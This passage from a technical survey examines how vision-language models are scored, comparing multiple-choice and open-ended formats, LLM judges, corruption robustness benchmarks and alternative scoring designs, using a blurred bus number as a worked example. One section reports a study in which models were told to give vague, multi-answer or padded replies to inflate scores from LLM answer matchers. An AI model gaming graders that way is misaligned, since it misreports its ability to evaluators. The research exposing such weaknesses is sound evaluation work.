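Open-ended scores have their own problem because someone has to decide whether each answer is right. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) measured how much that decision matters on six sets of questions about videos. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered every question with and without answer options. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, then rated each open answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted ratings of at least 80 as correct.

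They also tried to turn the open answers back into multiple-choice ones. A separate model, which could not see the video, received each open answer with the list of options and picked the option closest in meaning. If the two formats differed only in how wording is scored, this matching should return the score to the multiple-choice level.

| Questions | Multiple choice | Open, judged by Claude | Open, judged by GPT | Open, matched to an option |
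|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 86.7% | 63.2% | 54.0% | 77.1% |
| EgoSchema | 80.6% | 22.6% | 30.2% | 73.9% |
| LVBench | 84.1% | 63.8% | 56.0% | 67.7% |
| QBench-Video | 74.7% | 64.2% | 60.3% | 66.2% |
| Perception Test | 82.6% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 69.8% |
| Video-MME v2 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 49.3% |

Matching closed only part of the gap between multiple-choice scores and Claude's verdicts on the open answers, leaving between 6.7 points (EgoSchema) and 18.9 points (Video-MME v2). On EgoSchema, matching removed 51 of the 58 points, so most of that gap came from strict grading of the open answers. On LVBench, it removed only 4 of 20 points.

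The size of the gap also depends on the judge. On NExT-QA it is 23.5 points if Claude grades the answers and 32.7 if GPT does. Claude accepted fewer answers than GPT on EgoSchema but more on the other five sets. The judges' largest disagreement was 11.9 points, for an automated agent that searches a video step by step before it answers. Repeating the grading hardly changed the scores, with a median standard deviation of 0.03 points, so these disagreements reflect different standards rather than noise.

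Piercy and colleagues used such agents to test at which stage the options help. Three agents searched each video without the options and saw them only at the final step. In all 18 combinations of agent and question set, their accuracy was within 3.4 points of their accuracy with the options visible from the start. The options therefore helped mainly in choosing an answer from evidence the agents already had, and had little effect on how well they searched. At the final step, the agents could still reinterpret that evidence in light of the options, rather than only pick a letter.

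On EgoSchema, the answer options also matter more than the video. Gemini scored 47.6% on multiple choice without the video, well above its open-ended score with the video, whichever judge graded it. Comparing those two scores alone would therefore give a misleading picture of how well the model understands the video.

*Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and colleagues, 2026) reports a narrower test, in which models had to say in what order a named character changes outfits during a television episode. Three open-source models scored 23% to 38% when choosing among five possible orders. Without the options they lost 18 to 25 points, and none of 151 open answers was fully correct. Guessing among five options gives 20%, so a loss of that size is about what we would expect from models that can't do the task in either format. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.2% with the options and lost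 only 12 points without them.

### Do the two formats rank models alike?

A gap of 23 points would do little harm to a comparison of models if every model had the same gap. The SpatiaLab scores already show that they don't. Rosenthal and colleagues measured the effect on rankings by asking seven vision-language models the questions from three datasets in both formats, with a language model as the judge of the open answers. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ. For every pair of models, this measure checks whether both formats put the same one ahead:

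$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 if as many pairs agree as disagree, and −1 for opposite rankings.

| Dataset | Kendall's τ | Approximate share of pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 0.09 | 55% |
| HRBench-4K | 0.52 | 76% |
| V*Bench | 0.67 | 84% |

On A-OKVQA, multiple-choice scores are barely better than chance at predicting which of two models gives more correct open-ended answers. The two formats agree moderately on the other two datasets, which test fine detail in large photographs.

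Seven models make only 21 pairs, so these coefficients are rough. If the two rankings were unrelated, τ would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.32. The V*Bench result is about two standard deviations above zero and the HRBench-4K result about one and a half. The low value for A-OKVQA may also have a cause unrelated to visual perception. LLaVA-OV's accuracy on this dataset depended heavily on how the options were labelled, and a model that can't copy a label can fall in the ranking however good the questions are.

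AutoConverter's ranking test found much closer agreement, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.97. This doesn't contradict the weaker agreement described above, because the test used other datasets with newly written distractors. It may also have used a different correlation coefficient, which can give a different value for the same two rankings.

Rosenthal and colleagues also gave each model its own open answer and then asked the multiple-choice question again. If choosing a letter only recorded an answer the model already had, the models should have carried their answers over and kept their open-ended ranking. Accuracy rose above the open-ended level for most models, but the open-ended ranking was not consistently restored, and the label format still affected the scores. Some of the open answers were wrong, so the extra text may have misled the models. The judge is also a weakness, because it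 came from the same model family as some of the models it graded, and the researchers did not check its verdicts systematically on all the datasets.

### R-Bench, where both formats meet corruption

Li and colleagues gave their corruption benchmark, R-Bench, three tasks with 495 questions each: multiple choice, a free answer of fewer than ten words, and a caption of about 40 words. The 33 kinds of corruption occur at seven steps between the scene and the model: an object moves or something blocks the view, the lens fogs up, the sensor adds noise, a program compresses the file, blocks go missing in transmission, the receiver decodes the colours wrongly, or software meant to improve the picture damages it. The team used software to add most of these to existing pictures. For some of the scene and lens corruptions, they drove a camera on a small robot through buildings and streets, took a clean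 photograph, then took another after introducing the corruption.

Each task is scored differently. For multiple choice, a program checks the letter. If the reply contains no letter, a GPT model judges whether it means the same as the key. The score is either 0 or 1. For free answers, the GPT model compares the reply with the reference and grades its completeness, precision and relevance between 0 and 1. For captions, it grades how well the reply covers each point in the reference. It grades every reply five times, and the final score is the weighted average.

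R-Bench defines absolute robustness as the score on the corrupted image, and relative robustness as a product of two scores:

$$R_a=\text{Score}(y,\,a_{\text{corr}}),\qquad R_r=\text{Score}(y,\,a_{\text{clean}})\times\text{Score}(a_{\text{clean}},\,a_{\text{corr}}).$$

Here $y$ is the reference answer, and $a_{\text{clean}}$ and $a_{\text{corr}}$ are the model's answers to the clean and corrupted image. The second formula is meant to give a model credit only if it was right on the clean image and kept the same answer on the corrupted one.

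In multiple choice, the product is 1 when both answers are correct and 0 otherwise. Subtracting its average from absolute robustness gives the share of questions that a model answered correctly on the corrupted image but not on the clean one. For GPT-4o, absolute robustness averages 77.8% over the three strengths and the product averages 68.5%, so this share is about 9%.

The same formula has a different effect on graded answers because it multiplies one partial credit by another. In the paper's example, the reference answer to a question about the weather is "Clear". A model answers "Sunny" on the clean image, which scores 0.8, and "Rainy" on the corrupted one, which scores 0.4 against "Sunny", so its relative robustness is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. GPT-4o's captions average 0.41 on absolute robustness and only 0.22 on relative robustness, although the model may have described the damaged images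 nearly as well as the clean ones. Relative robustness is therefore not comparable between the multiple-choice part and the other two parts.

The weather example also shows how lenient partial credit can be. "Rainy" earns 0.3 when the reference answer is "Clear", its opposite, which is more than the 0.25 that a random guess on a four-option question earns on average.

### Results by task and strength

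In *Robust-U1*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran R-Bench on newer models, including their own. Their model, built on BAGEL, which can read and generate images, generates a repaired version of the corrupted image and then uses both images to answer. The table combines both sets of results. Each cell gives absolute robustness at low, middle and high corruption strength, on a scale from 0 to 100.

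| Model | Multiple choice | Free answer | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of R-Bench's 20 models | 63.1 / 60.8 / 56.7 | 59.6 / 59.2 / 58.3 | 38.5 / 37.7 / 36.1 |
| GPT-4o | 81.8 / 77.4 / 73.9 | 71.8 / 72.9 / 69.0 | 42.4 / 42.0 / 40.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 47.1 / 46.0 / 47.0 | 60.5 / 56.8 / 62.1 | 34.6 / 34.3 / 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.1 / 60.2 / 57.3 | 48.7 / 48.5 / 49.0 | 37.8 / 37.0 / 33.3 |
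| Robust LLaVA | 33.5 / 26.1 / 30.5 | 26.1 / 22.1 / 24.4 | 0.7 / 0.7 / 0.7 |
| BAGEL | 71.8 / 65.8 / 57.9 | 65.0 / 61.3 / 61.5 | 46.9 / 46.3 / 42.9 |
| Robust-U1 | 73.5 / 73.3 / 67.7 | 70.7 / 71.6 / 69.3 | 82.7 / 80.6 / 76.4 |

In the results from Li and colleagues, the average multiple-choice score falls by 6.4 points from low to high corruption strength, while the free-answer score falls by 1.3 and the caption score by 2.4. At high strength, the average free-answer score is slightly above the multiple-choice score, and 12 of the 20 models do better on free answers than on multiple choice, up from 6 at low strength. These results don't support Li and colleagues' inference that corruption causes more errors as the required output gets more complex. They based it on the observation that models do best on multiple choice, then on free answers, then on captions. In the results from Tang and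 colleagues, all nine models also lose more points on multiple choice than on free answers.

In R-Bench, multiple-choice accuracy fell almost five times as far as open-ended accuracy. A helpful list of options should make the drop smaller. If guessing were the only difference between the formats, the drop with four options would be three quarters of the drop without them.

The most likely explanation is that the tasks use different questions. Blur will lower accuracy more on a multiple-choice question about a small detail, such as the number of signs on a street, than on an open-ended question about something large. R-Bench therefore can't isolate the effect of the format.

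Even the comparison between strengths has this problem. The published multiple-choice scores fit 170 questions at low strength, 161 at middle and 164 at high, or 495 in total. Each question thus seems to appear at only one strength, so the high-strength questions may simply be harder. Averaging over the 20 models, or adding the nine from the later paper, doesn't remove that difference, because all of them answered the same questions. The scores of six of the original models fit these counts only if the scores for two strengths were swapped in the table. Swapping them back changes the averages by at most about one point, and free answers still score higher at high strength.

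### People, captions and rankings

Five people also took the test, and Li and colleagues averaged their scores after dropping the highest and the lowest. On corrupted images, people scored 90.9% on multiple choice, 67.8 on free answers and 42.5 on captions. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than people on free answers, at 71.2. The researchers attribute this to open questions that different people answer differently. If so, even someone who sees the picture clearly would score well below 100 on free answers, and a score of 60 there does not mean the same as a 60 on multiple choice.

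This makes the scores of Robust-U1's captions look odd, because at 76 to 83 they are nearly twice those of the human captions. The model is unlikely to have detected twice as much in a damaged photograph as a person did. Its captions may be longer or closer in style to the references, or Tang and colleagues may have graded them differently. Whatever the cause, the estimated benefit of repairing the image depends heavily on the task. At low strength, Robust-U1 scores 1.8 points higher than BAGEL on multiple choice, 5.7 higher on free answers and 35.9 higher on captions.

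Robust LLaVA, whose image encoder was trained to resist adversarial distortions, is an example of the opposite. Its captions score below 1, which means the judge accepts almost nothing in them as a correct description of the pictures. It still scores 26% to 34% on multiple choice, about what guessing would earn on questions with three or four options. A reader who saw only the multiple-choice scores might think the model had about two fifths of GPT-4o's ability.

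The tasks also rank models differently. When we average each model's scores over the three strengths, the Spearman rank correlation between multiple choice and free answers is 0.62 (1 means identical order) for the original 20 models. LLaVA-1.5 is last on multiple choice but ninth on free answers. DeepSeek-VL rises from 12th to third, while Gemini Flash falls from third to 11th. Because the questions also differ, this correlation is weaker evidence about the format's effect than Rosenthal and colleagues' coefficients, but it shows that a robustness ranking from one part of R-Bench can't replace a ranking from another.

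### Dysca

Generated images could solve the problem of unmatched questions, because their makers know what the images should show. In *Dysca*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated images from written descriptions such as "white color kettle, on the lawn", and used the same descriptions to produce questions and answers automatically. The benchmark has 617,000 question-answer pairs, divided into multiple-choice, true-or-false and free-form types, and includes both clean and corrupted images.

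However, the two tasks differ even when they use the same picture. In the free-form task, the model describes the picture and a program measures how similar the description is to the text used to generate the picture, whereas in the multiple-choice task the model identifies the object.

The main results don't separate the three types either, giving only one average per model. Corruption changed that average by at most 1.6 points and raised it for 11 of the 26 models. Zhang and colleagues had removed the harshest corruptions because people could no longer recognise the content or style of the pictures, so the remaining ones probably left most answers visible. With such mild damage, even separate scores would reveal little about the format gap.

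Dysca suggests that open-ended scores can also have a floor above zero if the scoring gives credit for generic text. Without images, the models averaged about 35 over the three question types, which the researchers describe as comparable to guessing. Guessing earns 25 on multiple choice and 50 on true or false, so the models must have averaged about 30 on the free-form questions. A description of a picture that the model never saw would then earn 30 points out of 100 for its similarity to the reference.

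None of these studies tests a model on the same question and image in both formats at several corruption severities. We can therefore reason about how corruption changes the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores, but we don't yet have direct measurements.

### How blur would change the gap for the bus

The bus with the number 48 shows why the gap should change at all. Suppose that $M$ numbers are consistent with what a reader can still see, and that $m$ of the listed options are among them. If the reader has no reason to prefer any of these, the format gap is

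$$G=\frac{1}{m}-\frac{1}{M}.$$

On a sharp photograph, both $m$ and $M$ are 1 and there is no gap. As blur hides the second digit, then the first digit, then the length of the number, $M$ grows from 1 to 10, then to 90, and finally to 999 if bus numbers can have up to three digits. But $m$ cannot exceed the number of options.

| Still visible | Open question | Options 48, 17, 152, 6 | Options 48, 43, 152, 6 | Options 48, 43, 46, 40 |
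|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two digits, the first a 4 | 10% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Two digits | 1.1% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Nothing | 0.1% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

With the first list, the gap goes from 0 to 90 points, then falls to 49 and 25. With the second it is 0, 40, 49 and 25, and with the third 0, 15, 24 and 25. Some corruption widens the gap with all three lists, because the reader can eliminate options or guess among them but needs the exact number to answer the open question. More corruption narrows the gap again with the first two lists, because the reader can eliminate fewer options. Once nothing is visible, the multiple-choice score is at chance and the open-ended score is almost zero, so the gap is about 25 points.

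So a single number for the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores would depend on how severely the tester corrupted the images. The same model could show equal gaps under mild and severe blur, and twice that gap at a level in between.

The gap would grow much less if the answer to the open question were easier to guess. Asked what colour the bus is, somebody who saw nothing could answer "red" and often be right, so $M$ would stay small and the open-ended score would also have a substantial floor. Yes/no questions are the extreme case, because the question already contains both possible answers and printing them as options adds nothing.

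### What could hide the widening

Scoring rules can shrink or reverse the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores without any change in what the reader sees. For example, when the options are 48, 43, 152 and 6 and the reader can see a 4, circular scoring puts the multiple-choice score below the open-ended score of 10%, even though the options are as helpful as before.

A lenient judge has a similar effect from the other side. If it gives half credit for any two-digit number that begins with 4, the reader's expected open-ended score is

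$$0.1\times1+0.9\times0.5=0.55,$$

or 55%, and the open question suddenly appears easier than the multiple-choice one. On the sharp photograph the same judge changes nothing, because the reader gets full marks anyway. Its leniency therefore affects only the corrupted score, and it makes the reader look more robust. Partial credit of this kind may be one reason why R-Bench's free answers hardly decline with strength.

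A judge that is strict about wording distorts the comparison differently. If it rejects one correct answer in five, whether the image is sharp or blurred, the open-ended scores become 80% on sharp photographs and 8% on blurred ones. The accuracy drop shrinks from 90 to 72 points, but relative robustness is still 0.1. The format gap on sharp photographs is now 20 points, none of it caused by elimination or guessing.

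For this reason the change in the gap is more informative than its size on corrupted images. If we write $A^{\text{mc}}$ for multiple-choice accuracy and $A^{\text{open}}$ for open-ended accuracy, then

$$G_{\text{corr}}-G_{\text{clean}}=\big(A^{\text{open}}_{\text{clean}}-A^{\text{open}}_{\text{corr}}\big)-\big(A^{\text{mc}}_{\text{clean}}-A^{\text{mc}}_{\text{corr}}\big).$$

Corruption widens the gap exactly when the open-ended score drops by more points than the multiple-choice score. With the strict judge and the second list, the gap widens by 72 minus 50, or 22 points, compared with 40 for a judge that accepts every correct wording. Subtracting the clean gap doesn't fully cancel the effect of the judge's strictness, because a strict judge accepts fewer answers on clean images, which leaves fewer to lose when the images are blurred.

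Non-answers instead widen the gap between the two scores. Without options, a reader may reply that the number is too blurry, which scores zero. If it does this on half of the blurred photographs, its open-ended score falls from 10% to 5%. A multiple-choice prompt that allows only a letter makes the same reader guess, so its multiple-choice score stays at 50%.

### A test that would settle it

Unlike R-Bench, SpatiaLab has the same 1,400 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. A researcher could blur its photographs at five severities and test both formats at each severity and on the clean originals. For this one kind of corruption, that would require 16,800 replies per model, about a fifth of the 80,655 that each model gave on BENCH-C's corrupted images.

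Two additions would make the result much easier to interpret. At least two judges should grade the open answers, and people should check a sample of the verdicts at every severity, because vague answers such as "forty-something" will become more common as the blur gets stronger, and judges may differ most on those. People should also answer both versions of some blurred questions. Their scores on the two versions differed by 22.6 points on the clean photographs. If blur widened that gap as much as it widened the models' gap, the questions and the grading would be a more likely cause than anything peculiar to the models.

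## Can answers be checked against options the model never sees?

A scorer can hide the options from the model and still mark its answer against them, or against the key alone. Three designs from 2025 try this: nlg2choice looks for the nearest option on the hidden list, answer matching compares the reply with the key, and ReVeL rewrites the question so that a simple rule can check most answers. The blurred bus is a good test for all three. An honest reader who can see only that its number has two digits and starts with 4 would answer "forty-something".

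### nlg2choice

*You May Speak Freely* (Lawrence, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces nlg2choice, a method for fine-grained recognition, where the list of options may contain hundreds of bird species. The model first answers an open question about the photograph, such as "What is the species of bird in this image?" It then receives its own answer as text, without the photograph, and picks the species on the list that the answer most likely means. Constrained decoding keeps this second answer on the list by allowing only tokens that continue one of the listed names.

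The table compares this with printing the whole list in the prompt beside the photograph. There were 200 bird species and 102 kinds of flower.

| Model | Birds, list shown | Birds, nlg2choice | Flowers, list shown | Flowers, nlg2choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 38.7% | 59.9% | 69.2% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 13.5% | 49.6% | 44.8% | 62.2% |
| InternVL3 | 22.3% | 18.5% | 35.2% | 37.5% |

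Hiding the answer options from the model helped in five of the six cases. But the advantage disappeared on questions with four options, which is about how many most corruption tests offer. Across five sets of these questions, nlg2choice changed the models' average accuracy by between −0.03 and +0.58 points compared with asking for a letter.

That is surprising because models usually lose many points when the options are removed. The text-only step probably recovers those points, since it can rule out options that don't fit the reply and has to choose one even if the reply is useless.

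In the bus example, this allows as much guessing as showing the options would. The hidden options are 48, 43, 152 and 6, so when the answer is "forty-something", the text-only step has to guess between 48 and 43. That answer scores 50% on average, the same as if the reader had seen the list.

Forced choice can turn a misreading into a correct answer. If the correct answer is 48 and the model outputs "43", the nearest of the hidden options 48, 17, 152 and 6 is arguably 48. Lawrence and colleagues found that 34.6% of the free replies they labelled named something outside the list, and they suspect that many of these were still matched to the correct option. One example is "Glaucous Gull", a different species from the listed "Glaucous-winged Gull" but close in name.

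### Adding a "no match" outcome

To stop the scorer from guessing, the text-only step can return "no match" unless exactly one option fits the reply. The distractors still affect the score, though. The reply "forty-something" gets no credit when the options are 48, 43, 152 and 6, because two of them fit, but it gets a full point when they are 48, 17, 152 and 6. A stricter rule would accept an option only if the reply names it, which would make the distractors irrelevant.

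The scorer has to make this decision because models can't be relied on to make it. *Seeing without Looking* added an "unknown" option to questions about images. With heavy noise mixed into the images, Qwen3-32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time and Gemma-12B 78%, but LLaVA-7B and Qwen3-8B never did. With no image at all, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-12B never chose it either.

A "no match" outcome also doesn't prevent the model from guessing in its free answer. If it says "48" just because it must answer, it is right one time in ten.

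### Answer matching

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes answer matching, which uses no distractors. The tested model gets only the question. A second language model, the matcher, then gets the question, the reply and the reference answer, and decides whether the reply means the same as the reference answer. This is easier than judging a reply without a reference, because the matcher doesn't have to solve the problem itself.

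They measured how well different scoring methods agree with a trusted verdict, using Scott's π:

$$\pi=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $P_e$ the share expected by chance. Plain agreement would be misleading, since a grader who accepts every reply agrees 70% of the time if 70% of the replies are right. The next table covers difficult problems from MATH, a text-only set whose answers a program can check.

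| Scoring method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Each option judged separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without the reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as a matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a matcher | 0.98 |

A very small model given the reference answer did much better than a very large one without it. People also graded about 800 replies on each of two question sets with answers in ordinary language, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. The larger matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other, and even the small Qwen3-4B came close. The human graders also compared replies with the reference answer, so this agreement would not reveal whether the reference itself was wrong.

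The agreement figures cover only questions that both graders considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single correct answer. This filter removed more than half of the questions. For example, "Which of these signs is closest to the bus?" may have no clear answer without the options. The remaining questions were more often about science and mathematics, so a converted test doesn't cover quite the same abilities as the original.

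### Solving the test from the options alone

Chandak and colleagues also show how much a list of options can reveal about the correct answer. They trained Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without seeing the question or the image, then tested it on lists held out from training. The model scored 51% on MMMU-Pro, where chance is 10%. In one MMLU-Pro question about entropy, nine of the ten options end in the unit J/K, and the correct one is 0.

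The 51% may be too high because the researchers combined two versions of MMMU-Pro that present the same questions in different ways. Unless they kept both copies of a question on the same side of the split, the model may have seen some of the test lists in training. The figure also comes from a model trained on such lists, and an ordinary model may score much lower. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B scored 41% after this training but 23% without it.

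Blur doesn't affect clues of this kind. Answer matching removes them, although the wording of the question can still give something away.

### What a matcher does with a vague answer

A strict matcher should reject "forty-something" when the reference answer is 48, so a reader who made out the first digit but not the second gets the same score as one who saw nothing.

A lenient matcher might accept a vague reply, and the agreement figures above are little help in judging this risk because the team didn't test deliberately vague replies. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) told models to be vague and include several answers when unsure, to write at length, or to contradict a correct answer later in the reply. Four matchers graded the replies, which were all to text-only questions. Average scores fell in almost every case. The exception was Gemma-2-2B, a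 small matcher that was far too generous on GPQA-Diamond and sometimes accepted every reply in a group.

Partial credit was easier to exploit than right-or-wrong scoring. With GPT-4.1 mini both answering and matching, the vague reply scored higher than the ordinary one on 3.8% of GPQA's conceptual questions under right-or-wrong scoring, but on 34.9% when the matcher could give any score from 0 to 1. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the second figure counts a score increase of 0.1 as a success. A corruption test that allows partial credit still needs a fixed rule for how much credit a vague answer gets.

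### ReVeL

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, try to avoid the matcher wherever they can. Their framework, ReVeL, uses a language model to sort multiple-choice questions into four categories and rewrite each in a suitable way:

- **Numeric.** The new question states the unit and the format, and a program compares the numbers.
- **Keywords.** The answer is a name or short term, and the rewriting model lists acceptable variants, such as "BMW" and "Bayerische Motoren Werke".
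- **Open answers.** The answer needs a phrase or sentence, so a language model has to grade it.
- **Per-option verification.** The question makes no sense without its options, so the tested model marks each one true or false, and every mark has to be right.

In the last category, the model still sees the options. The table therefore lists separately the share of questions that a rule can check and the share that still show the options. The accuracy losses are averages and ranges for the 14 models that the team did not train, calculated from the published scores. MMLU-Pro has no images.

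| Benchmark | Checked by rule | Options still shown | Average loss (points) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA | 95.9% | 50.3% | 15.7 | 6.0–24.2 |
| MMMU | 83.0% | 18.2% | 19.5 | 11.9–27.9 |
| MME-RealWorld | 71.6% | 12.6% | 12.8 | 9.2–17.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 79.2% | 19.9% | 13.3 | 9.1–17.0 |

The 95.9% for EMMA, a set of physics and chemistry problems, depends on true-or-false lists for half the questions. Only 45.6% of its questions both omit the options and have an answer that a rule can check.

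The abstract of *Beyond Multiple Choice*, as published at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026, says that multiple choice inflates scores by up to 20 points, but the largest loss in the results is 27.9 points, for InternVL3-8B on MMMU. Not all of the lost points were undeserved. GPT-5 fell from 79.2% to 59.5% on MMMU, and if the questions have four options, guessing alone would explain about 10 of the points it lost. True-or-false lists are also harder to get completely right. A model that judges each of five statements correctly 90% of the time, independently, gets all five right only 59% of the time. When Liu and colleagues converted MMMU-Pro questions into such lists, 63% to 86% of the models' wrong answers marked more than one option as true.

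The grading was accurate. Of 600 sampled replies, ReVeL's combination of rules and a language model graded 98.5% correctly, compared with 97.3% for a language model alone. But on the MMMU replies, the language model alone did slightly better.

Rewriting can also introduce new clues. One question asks what Goya was doing when he made a painting, and the options include political exile, military service and study in Rome. The rewritten version asks what "professional position" he held, which makes exile and study unlikely even without the picture.

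The bus question would be numeric. If the rewritten version asked for "a two-digit number", it would reveal how many digits the number has, which a severe blur would otherwise hide. Without that hint, the rule compares the reply with 48, so "forty-something" scores zero, as it does with a strict matcher.

### Credit for the digit that was read

Some scoring methods give credit for an answer that is correct but incomplete. Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, place the reply and the reference on a tree that runs from general to specific. Let $P$ be the set of points on the path from the root to the reply, and $T$ the set on the path to the reference. For a single answer,

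$$\text{precision}=\frac{|P\cap T|}{|P|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|P\cap T|}{|T|}.$$

Precision falls when the reply contains something wrong, and recall falls when it leaves something out. In one example, the picture shows a train and the model answers "a mode of transport", which gets a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75.

Their trees cover plants, animals and everyday things, but the method also works for the bus number. The tree could start with any number, then split by the number of digits, then by the first digit, and end at the exact number.

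| Reply (reference 48) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "48" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "forty-something" | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| "a two-digit number" | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "a number" | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| "43" | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "152" | 0.25 | 0.25 |

This separates the careful reader from one who sees nothing, and precision also separates "forty-something" from the misreading "43". But this method has a floor too, since the answer "a number" gets a recall of 0.25 without the image. Leaving the root out of the count would fix that. The choice of tree is also somewhat arbitrary. This one ranks 43 above 38, although each has one wrong digit.

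A second method, from *Seeing is Believing? Mitigating OCR Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), scores text character by character. Its benchmark, KIE-HVQA, has 400 test questions about damaged receipts, identity cards and similar documents. A model should copy every character a person could still recognise and leave a space for the rest. For the bus, the correct reply would be a 4 and a space, and a model that wrote "48" would be making up the second digit.

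Under this scoring, a model that always reports exactly what is legible stays at 100% however bad the image gets, so the score reflects how faithfully the model reports what is legible more than how much information was lost. KIE-HVQA also reports an edit distance, the number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to reach the correct text, adjusted for length. If the correct text is taken to be the original number, 48, then "4" and "43" are each one edit away, so this distance doesn't distinguish a missing digit from an invented one.

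### The same blur under four rules

Suppose the reader describes only what it can see, and the hidden options are 48, 17, 152 and 6. In the "no match" column, an option is accepted if it is the only one that fits the description.

| Free answer as blur increases | Forced choice | With "no match" | Strict matching | Recall on the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "48" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| "forty-something" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.75 |
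| "a two-digit number" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| "I can't tell" | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0.25 |

Strict matching detects the first lost digit but nothing after it, and ReVeL's numeric rule would give the same results. Forced choice misses the first loss, and its score never falls below 25%. Only the tree registers every step, but someone has to build one for each kind of question.

The designs also differ in how much they depend on another model. In nlg2choice, each model normally interprets its own reply. On replies that clearly named a listed species, Qwen2.5-VL extracted its own answer correctly 98.0% of the time and Llama-3.2-Vision only 82.0%. When Qwen2.5-VL read Llama's replies instead, it extracted 98.7% correctly. A robustness test should therefore use one extractor for all models, or part of the difference in their scores will come from how well each reads text. These figures exclude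 vague replies, which would become more common under blur.

Chandak and colleagues found that evaluating 17 models with answer matching cost no more than with multiple choice. When given options, models often solved the problem first and then checked each option, and the extra text cost more than running the matcher. Answer matching would probably lose this advantage in a corruption test where models are told to reply with a single letter, as in VLM-RobustBench.

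ReVeL needs to rewrite each question only once, which saves model calls when the same question appears under many corruptions. On BENCH-C's corrupted images, answer matching would need one extra model call for each of the 80,655 replies from a tested model. If 17% of answers were open, as on MMMU, ReVeL would need about 14,000 extra calls, plus the one-time calls to sort and rewrite the questions.

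### Which designs have met corrupted images?

The published tests of nlg2choice and ReVeL used ordinary benchmark images, and the human-graded test of answer matching used no images. The tree-based scoring was also tested without added corruption.

Grading against a reference is more common on damaged images, though it is usually looser than answer matching. R-Bench grades its free answers this way, and Hao and colleagues do the same for MM-Vet's 218 open questions, with 48 corrupted versions of each image. In *RobustMAD*, Arunan, Li and colleagues (2026) asked small vision-language models about 410 pictures of manufactured products, some with defects, and repeated the questions after adding motion blur to half of the pictures and darkening the rest. A language model graded the open answers using references that people had checked. It scored completeness, relevance and style as well as technical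 accuracy, so a lower score under blur does not necessarily mean that the tested model saw less.

RobustMAD has both multiple-choice and open-ended questions about the same pictures, but they can't be matched one to one because there are 4,510 multiple-choice questions and 7,380 open-ended ones. KIE-HVQA is the only one of these tests that specifies, character by character, how much of a damaged image a correct answer should contain.

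Researchers could compare most of these scoring rules without running a vision-language model again. R-Bench's free-form answers, for instance, come from models that never saw any options, so researchers could score the same saved replies with a strict matcher, a forced choice and a choice that includes "no match". They would only need to write the hidden options.
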